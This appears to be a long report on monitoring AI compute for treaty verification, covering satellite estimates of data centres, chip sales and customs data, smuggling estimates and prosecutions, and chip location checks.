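The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the northern zone have few cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as average servers, so Cottier and Bye excluded these buildings as unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other two zones had dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

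They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed a cloud of water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. By August 2026 three of the buildings seemed to be running. For the fourth, they used a local government notice instead of a permit. According to the notice, the building completed its acceptance filing around 23 September, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* allows three more months to install the servers.

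Cooling equipment shows how much a building could use when full. Reports put the share of occupied racks in the district at about 76 per cent, which reduces the 286 MW to 216 MW. The three buildings already running account for 170 MW of this. From Huawei's estimated chip sales, Cottier and Bye inferred that these three contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100, so the newer chips provide

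105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents,

and the total is about 81,000. The 90 per cent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

That estimate is loose but good enough for Cottier and Bye's comparison. They put Horinger at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, and even the top of the interval is only about a tenth of the figure for Colossus 2 in the table above. They also searched China's main data-centre hubs and found just two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

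The assumption about which chips a site contains is the weakest point for a treaty monitor. It is reasonable at Horinger, where Huawei's own documents mention its servers. But the roofs would look the same in satellite images if the buildings contained chips as efficient as those in Abilene, and 170 MW would then support about 210,000 H100-equivalents.

### Cooling and customers that images miss

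Some large data centres have no obvious fans outside, which are the most useful sign to look for. Amazon's standard building is one example, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI cannot apply its cooling model to this design, though it expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

Even a perfect estimate of a site's hardware would not show who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often under secret terms, and several customers may share one site. The database labels guesses about users by confidence level. It lists Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user of the Omaha site, even though Google owns both the site and DeepMind.

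### How large a hidden site could be

Everything so far concerns owners who do not try to hide their data centres. For these, Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this on an experiment in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

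A 10 MW site fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, so its cooling equipment stands out. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A 1 MW site, however, can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that an owner would find it difficult to hide a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a site with 10,000 would need about five months to perform 10²⁶ operations, and a site with 100,000 would need about two weeks.

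A data centre could be hidden underground. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that governments already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction. It also suggests using infrared images, since a working data centre stays at nearly the same temperature day and night. Commercial infrared imaging is improving. SatVu, a British company, launched a satellite in March 2026 that can take thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels.

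The seabed is a less promising place to hide a data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model there on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Cooling would be manageable, and so would power, because undersea cables already carry far more than the 150 to 200 MW required. Repairs would be the main problem. When Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. To fix many common faults, someone has to unplug, clean or replace a part by hand. A state could install a great deal of spare equipment instead, but that would be expensive and time-consuming.

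Once the capsules were in place, heat would rarely reveal them except in shallow, calm water, and listening devices would work only slightly better. Their construction would be much easier to notice. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure hulls, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. These ships carry transponders that report their positions. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to choose an underground site, or one on land disguised as another kind of industry.

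Other evidence can be gathered without seeing the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking the records of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. It argues that whistleblower programmes and records of each chip's successive holders could work even if a state split its training among many small sites.

Counting chips also gives a rough upper limit on how many could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten start from an estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could jointly track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing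 Plan A*. That would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million untraced. The estimate assumes a deal between the two governments and access to the customer records of Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC.

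## Chip sales figures and customs statistics

Nvidia and TSMC publish their financial accounts but not their customer lists, and customs offices publish statistics on goods crossing their borders. Researchers use these figures to estimate how many AI chips exist and which countries have them, without having to locate the data centers.

### Why AI chips are countable

A leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so a purchase large enough to matter appears in somebody's accounts. Few companies design such chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) covers the main products of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

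Even fewer companies can make AI chips than design them. The advanced silicon wafers come from TSMC in Taiwan, which also does the specialised packaging that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the supply of wafers, packaging and memory the four leading designers use. These supplies limit how many chips each designer can sell.

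In practice the ceiling is approximate. In early 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to predict that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. You et al. now estimate that it got about 2 million.

### From revenue to chips

Companies rarely publish the number of chips they sell, so the basic calculation is

number of chips = revenue from the chip ÷ average price.

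Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter and comments on which products are selling. Prices come from journalists and analysts. Because every input is uncertain, You et al. run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from a plausible range for each input. They report the median and a 90 per cent range.

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave figures that can be used to check the method. He said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, which works out to $25,000 each. You et al. had attributed about $126 billion to the same chips. At $25,000 each, that would mean about 5 million chips, a quarter more than Huang's figure, but at $30,000 it would mean 4.2 million. Huang's numbers look rounded, so the disagreement may be smaller than it seems.

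Google doesn't sell most of its chips, called TPUs, but it buys them from the American company Broadcom, which publishes its revenue from AI semiconductors. For 2025 this was about $20 billion. Around 65 per cent came from custom processors, and Google probably accounted for 90 per cent of those:

$20 billion × 0.65 × 0.9 ≈ $12 billion.

The price is harder to establish. You et al. add up the cost of a chip's silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then allow for Broadcom's profit margin, which they estimate at around 60 per cent. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would then sell for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. They estimate a price of about $12,000 for the newest TPU of 2025, while one research firm estimated $8,000. A billion dollars would buy about 83,000 chips at the higher price and 125,000 at the lower.

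The latest result for Google covers the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, about 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the average chip was also about a fifth more powerful, so a monitor who counted only chips would have underestimated the increase.

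The figures for Amazon and Huawei are weaker. Amazon's is based on an estimated 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two sites in the data-centre database, on the assumption that these are about half of the total. Since Epoch AI measures that database's coverage against chip sales, the database and the sales figures are not independent for Amazon.

For Huawei, You and colleagues combine analysts' estimates that it produced 700,000 to 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. The US Commerce Department said 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely in China. You and colleagues estimate 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000. This range seems too narrow, because if the Commerce Department's number were a full count, the total would be only about 150,000 H100-equivalents even if every chip were the better model.

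### The world total

By the end of 2025 the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in 2025 that it had cut its installation time from about three months to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a server manufacturer, well before a cloud company receives them.

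The total is much larger now. You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were sales from that year. Growth at the same rate through 2026 would add

13.3 million × 2.5 ≈ 33 million,

for a total of around 53 million by the end of December. Allowing three to six months for installation, between 33 and 42 million of these would be running. This is an extrapolation, and it assumes that the older chips are still in use.

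### Owners and users

Large cloud companies own most of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* uses company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and data-centre research to divide the sales totals among owners. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use separately from ownership. The table gives its figures for December 2025.

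| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The evidence is much better for some companies than for others. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power, which analysts can use to estimate its number of chips. Part of the evidence for Anthropic is an internal OpenAI memo containing a guess at Anthropic's capacity. The estimated range for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products.

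The medians for the five frontier developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38 per cent of the compute in operation if chips take three months to install, and 51 per cent if they take six. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that the five developers probably had less than half of the compute. Much of the rest presumably runs smaller companies' models, or systems that choose advertisements and videos. A treaty that monitored only these five developers would leave a large amount of compute unmonitored.

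### Customs codes

Sales figures give little indication of which country a chip went to, but customs records do. Customs offices classify goods under the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes. The first six digits are the same everywhere, and each country can add more. Four codes matter most for AI:

- 8471.50, for processing units, which Nvidia uses for its servers
- 8473.30, for computer parts, which Nvidia uses for accelerators and graphics cards
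- 8471.80, for other computer units
- 8542.31, for processors shipped as separate chips

None of these codes isolates AI hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out that the codes alone cannot distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. Item counts are no more helpful. In March 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruled on the classification of one of Nvidia's GB300 racks, which has 18 trays with four GPUs each, and cited a subdivision of 8471.50. One "processing unit" in a customs table could therefore be a rack with 72 advanced AI chips or a small office server.

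Trade figures for a single customs code can be badly misleading. In 2023 the United States accounted for only 4.9 per cent of world imports of separate processors, less than Vietnam, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*. Hong Kong, which re-exports much of what it buys, came first with 20.2 per cent. Yet Epoch AI, which launched a database of AI chip imports in October 2026, estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The code for separate processors, 8542.31, also covers those for phones and cars, while AI chips often enter the United States inside servers.

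AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) found a similar gap in the records for chips of all kinds. Domestic production and recorded imports accounted for only about half of American chip consumption. Trade between Hong Kong and mainland China also inflates world totals, because the United Nations treats them as separate customs territories and counts a chip again when it crosses between them.

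The United States has been a partial exception since January 2026, when it put a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips, defined by processing performance and memory bandwidth. SoftwareSeni's *How the 25 percent AI chip tariff actually works* reports that importers must enter covered chips under tariff line 9903.79.01. Exempt imports, such as chips for American data centres, have their own lines, so customs officials should be able to separate both groups from ordinary computers. But the H100 falls below the thresholds, and the lines apply only to goods entering the United States.

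### How quickly countries publish

Countries publish their trade figures fairly quickly. Malaysia released its October 2026 trade totals on 20 November (Xinhua, *Malaysia's exports surge 61.1 pct in October to record high*, 2026). Taiwan, where much of the hardware originates, publishes even sooner, and analysts were discussing its April 2025 figures by 12 May. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) have used monthly trade data to track AI-related imports worldwide.

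Databases that reconcile many countries' records are much slower. In March 2026, the OEC's comparison still ended in 2023. BACI, a widely used database, also includes Taiwan in "Other Asia", according to World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain*. A government that wants recent data on Taiwan, the most important exporter, has to use Taiwan's own statistics.

### Comparing two countries' records

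Every legal shipment between two countries should appear twice in customs statistics, once as an export and once as an import. These two records are called mirror statistics, and a large gap between them can be a sign of smuggling.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records of trade in servers. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

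The method suits this trade because the exporter has more reason to lie than the importer. Someone smuggling American chips out of Malaysia needs to deceive Malaysian officials, who have required permits for such exports since 2025. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so the buyer has less reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

A gap can also have innocent causes, such as differences in valuation. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, and exporting countries usually leave them out. Even if this added a generous 10 per cent, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become only $0.66 billion, so valuation explains almost none of the gap.

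Differences in classification could explain more of the gap. If Malaysian exporters declare machines as computer parts and Chinese importers declare them as servers, the two countries' server figures will disagree even if nobody has hidden a shipment. An analyst can test this by adding the related codes together and seeing whether the gap shrinks. Even if it does, the wrong code may have been deliberate. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted servers worth $12.2 million that were falsely declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026).

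Re-exports are the most serious innocent explanation for a gap between China's import records and Malaysia's export records. Importers generally record where goods were made, while exporters record where they are sending them. If a factory in Malaysia makes a server and sells it to a dealer in Singapore, who resells it to a buyer in Shanghai, China may record an import from Malaysia and Malaysia an export to Singapore. Both records would be correct. An analyst can test this explanation by checking whether Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong are large enough to fill the gap, and whether those places recorded sending similar goods on to China.

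"Consistent with" is therefore the right strength for the claim. The server code also includes machines with no AI chips in them. If the whole gap did consist of Nvidia servers at about $35,000 per H100, the typical list price in Epoch AI's data, it would represent

$3.2 billion ÷ $35,000 ≈ 91,000 H100s.

More general trade figures would not have revealed a gap of this size. In October 2026 alone, Malaysia's exports of electrical and electronic products exceeded those of a year earlier by 58.5 billion ringgit, or about $14 billion. Shipments to Malaysia can also jump for reasons other than smuggling. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), citing Taiwanese figures, reports that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025. Malaysia was building its own data centres, and buyers may have been rushing to import GPUs before American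 export rules due that May.

Records of individual shipments are better evidence, but they cover far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the gap in the Malaysian figures.

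### How much of China's compute is smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling by all routes without using customs statistics. Its median estimate for the total by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

The figure combines two estimates. The diversion estimate starts from indictments and news investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI reduces this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling, which gives 530,000.

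The estimate depends most on the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators find. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 per cent, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent. If 150,000 of the reported H100-equivalents did reach China, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent.

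Reporters found roughly 70 to 100 sellers of banned chips in China in 2024. For its resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies a range for the number of sellers by a range for how many chips each sold per year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The estimate is 700,000 chips, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averages the two estimates, which makes the combined range narrower than either. That would be reasonable if their errors were unrelated, but both include some of the same cases, and probably some of the same chips, so the true uncertainty is likely greater than the published range.

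*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), written for the think tank Center for a New American Security, gives one of the two main rival estimates. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, produced the other by extending that work to 2025. The table shows all three estimates in H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI converted them.

| Estimate | 2024 | Total by end of 2025 |
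|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | None |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the figure above | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is 47 per cent above ChinaTalk's in H100-equivalents but only 23 per cent above it in number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest models. The agreement between the two estimates is not strong confirmation, because both draw on Grunewald and Fist's work. ChinaTalk started from their figure, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on their method.

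### Adding rented chips

These totals exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice that was generally legal before the American rule of November 2026. Grunewald (2026) includes these rented chips in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* and concludes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips "probably make up almost half of China’s AI compute".

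That is plausible alongside Epoch AI's numbers. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of the compute in China, the total there is about 2 million. The combined share would reach half if Chinese companies rented another 660,000 abroad:

(660,000 + 660,000) ÷ (1,980,000 + 660,000) = 50 per cent.

But Grunewald's share would be at least as uncertain as the smuggling estimates, and the rental market would add more uncertainty. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips alone would make up more than half of the compute in China.

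Rented chips also complicate any comparison between countries. If a Chinese company rents a server in Malaysia, import statistics count the server as Malaysian, ownership data assign it to the cloud company, and Grunewald's figure counts it as Chinese. Each source may be correct, but adding their totals together would count the server three times.

### Sold chips and working chips

A chip's last customs or sales record can date from long before anyone switches it on. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting for China to approve large-scale imports. Because an H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, this unused stockpile is almost as large as Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

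Installed chips can be moved again. Customs records track them only to a border, and sales records only to the first buyer. Nvidia's own auditors at first could not find about 50,000 of the at least 136,000 chips that one customer had bought. This is one reason American policymakers have become interested in location verification, the use of technical methods to establish where a chip is. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) discusses location verification with Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET.

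Totals reveal even less about what the chips are doing. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development, which includes training. Half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents, at 40 per cent of peak speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 870,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 145,000 seconds, or about 40 hours.

OpenAI could shift that much compute from serving customers to a training run for a weekend without buying or moving any chips, so the shift would not appear in its suppliers' accounts or in customs statistics.

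## Investigations and court cases on chip smuggling

Customs figures can suggest that servers went missing between Malaysia and China, but they don't identify who moved them or who has them now. Investigators and prosecutors can establish this for individual shipments, sometimes tracing specific servers by serial number. But they can only pursue smuggling that somebody has noticed, and the smugglers they catch may not be typical.

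### Purchases in Chinese public records

Chinese state institutions publish procurement documents, some of which name restricted American chips. C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 of these procurement documents for an earlier investigation with The New York Times.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a C4ADS report, combines Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes by which Nvidia chips probably reach users in China. Universities and research institutes buy them from local suppliers. Traders send them through third countries, as in the 50 shipments that C4ADS found in trade data. Companies with unclear owners import large quantities into Southeast Asia. The main example is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

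The direct purchases are the easiest to follow. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes one by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute under the industry ministry. The institute awarded Unigroup Guoxin a contract that included four Nvidia A100s for a communications management platform. Corporate records indicated that Unigroup Guoxin belonged to Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked conglomerate. C4ADS established that Unigroup Guoxin was not an authorised Nvidia distributor as of 24 June 2026.

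This links the supplier to the end user, but it doesn't show how the chips entered China. The United States has restricted exports of the A100 to China since October 2022, and the supplier could in principle have sold stock from before that date.

C4ADS found that universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026 for about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each. Kondi writes that her findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because she counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents. Buyers often include the chips in multimillion-dollar orders for many other products. But some documents record only an intention to buy. For example, C4ADS cites a Shanghai Maritime University tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards, for which the university had not yet awarded the contract.

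Baptista, a Reuters reporter, found notices from Beihang University for a Super Micro system with four A100s and from the Harbin Institute of Technology for one with eight. Both universities are on an American export blacklist. They could publish these details because China does not ban the purchases. The Chinese government could end this source of information by telling universities to leave out chip names.

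### A guilty plea in Texas

American prosecutors have bank records, shipping papers and sometimes video, so their evidence is usually more complete. In Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $25,000 to $35,000 each, that is about 4,600 to 6,400 chips.

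Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* describes one shipment. On 12 November 2024, Hsu travelled from Houston to North Carolina to inspect the chips. He then sent shipping papers that falsely labelled them "Computer Servers". The chips left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong without the required licence. The first intervention the article reports came three months later, on 24 February 2025, when Commerce Department agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta.

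KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster, reported that prosecutors traced more than $50 million in wire transfers to companies and individuals with links to China. The US attorney called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI diversion case. The court scheduled his sentencing for February 2026.

The $160 million includes attempted exports, so it does not measure the value of chips that reached China. Authorities seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the wider operation.

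Two other men were in custody by December 2025, charged but not convicted. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) identifies them as Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Prosecutors in Houston allege that an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings on equipment with labels for a nonexistent brand, "SANDKYAN".

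### The Super Micro case

In a much larger case, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment in March 2026 against three people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American server maker: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Supermicro (2026) said that it was not a defendant, and that it had put the two employees on leave and dropped the contractor.

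Prosecutors allege that the group sent servers through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, repackaged them there and shipped them to China with false documents. According to Converge Digest's account of the indictment, the servers bought in 2024 and 2025 were worth $2.5 billion, and prosecutors specifically allege that about $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often describe the case as a $2.5 billion smuggling scheme. At $35,000 per H100, $2.5 billion would buy about 71,000 chips and $510 million about 15,000, so a monitor who confused the two figures could be wrong by a factor of almost five.

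The allegations about inspections are the most useful for monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say that the inspectors saw non-working dummy machines and that the real servers were already in China.

The Commerce Department had planned its own inspection for December. The indictment describes a recording from the day before, in which Sun and others used a hair dryer to loosen and swap serial-number stickers. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis report that surveillance video showed workers moving labels from real servers to dummies. Prosecutors also allege that Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm, and these attempts to deceive the inspectors are now evidence against the defendants.

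Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, as China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports. He must testify if prosecutors ask, and the court will sentence him in September 2027. His plea does not prove the charges against the others. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large.

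### Methods, serial numbers and totals

These cases help explain how an export record can look correct when the chips are going somewhere else. In a Los Angeles case that EconoTimes summarises, goods left the United States with apparently valid papers for Malaysia or Singapore, and exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time. In a Tampa case, the buyer was Janford Realtor, a company that prosecutors say never completed a property deal. An analyst with only trade statistics would have seen ordinary exports in the first case and might have seen nothing unusual in the second.

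Serial numbers are potentially the most valuable detail because each identifies a single machine, while a customs code covers thousands of different ones. If a manufacturer recorded a server's serial number in California and an investigator found the same server in Shanghai, re-exports or differences in valuation could not account for the finding. Given the alleged sticker-swapping, the number has to come from the machine's electronics and not its case.

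The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. Such counts are a poor measure of smuggling because the departments might charge more people if they had more investigators, even if smuggling fell.

The cases also differ greatly in size. The servers that Super Micro's associates allegedly diverted in about three weeks were worth 300 times as much as all the chips C4ADS found in more than six months of procurement records. Missing one large case could therefore matter more than finding hundreds of small ones. The think tank CNAS (2025), which published Grunewald and Fist's estimate of total smuggling, describes it as an extrapolation from known cases rather than a sum of confirmed ones.

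### Megaspeed and rented chips

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Kondi cites reports by Bloomberg and The New York Times that Megaspeed became Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. That would buy about 130,000 H100s at $35,000 each. She adds that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

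A Chinese company that rents a server in Malaysia from a cloud company uses it over the internet. The server never leaves Malaysia, so an inspector can find every machine in its place. This arrangement was generally legal before the remote-access rule, while smuggling the same server into China would have been a crime, even though the company might have trained the same model in both cases.

These activities can be hard to tell apart from outside, since a company that really rents out chips could also divert some of them. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, but the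 two departments announced no charges in their statement of 16 November 2026.

A week later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, a trade blacklist (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. In the official rule, the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

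Megaspeed says it cooperated with American inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)). A full count that others could check would help to answer the smuggling question, but it would not address the rental question unless it also covered the customers.

Renting and reselling chips can also begin inside the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found US-based companies with Chinese owners leasing or selling advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia's first sale in such a chain may look domestic.

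### Locating chips after sale

The simplest way to follow a chip is to hide a tracker in its shipment. The tracker shows where the box went, but it stops being useful if a smuggler finds it or repackages the servers, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. Its battery life is also limited, so it is better suited to investigating a particular shipment than to monitoring chips for years.

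A location check uses the chip itself. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message, or ping, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip replies to a computer in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it can be at most

200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres away.

Dividing by two accounts for the round trip. Southern China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because a busy network could also cause the delay. If there is no reply, the chip may be in China, but it may also be broken, disconnected or still in a warehouse. The chip must also sign its replies with a secret key, or another computer could answer for it.

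In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and in November 2026 they were considering adding it to the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and pings as possible methods. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

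These options differ greatly in strength, and the bill lets the Commerce Department choose among them. If the department accepted a buyer's own statement, the check would add little to existing paperwork. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, makes a good objection to the bill's wording on inspections. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice, so a buyer could prepare for them. The alleged events before the Commerce Department's visit in December 2025 show what a buyer might do with a day's warning. Inspectors could make dummy servers harder to use by switching on a random selection of servers and having each chip identify itself electronically.

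Even a perfect location check would not have shown who Megaspeed's customers were, because a chip in Malaysia gives the same reply whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

### Exchange between enforcement agencies

The visit to Megaspeed by American agents and Singaporean police is the clearest public example of two governments working together on a chip-smuggling investigation. Only the United States could demand Nvidia's sales records, and only Singapore had authority over the premises. The American departments have published the sequence of events, but not the inventory or what the agents found.

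Other governments are pursuing their own cases. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. Countries investigating different stages of the same route may count some of the same servers, and outsiders cannot remove the duplicates without serial numbers.

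Governments do not appear to share a register of these cases or of the serial numbers in them. Agencies seem to exchange information when an investigation requires it, and they have good reasons for secrecy while suspects are free. In the Hsu case, many court records were still unavailable online after prosecutors announced his guilty plea.

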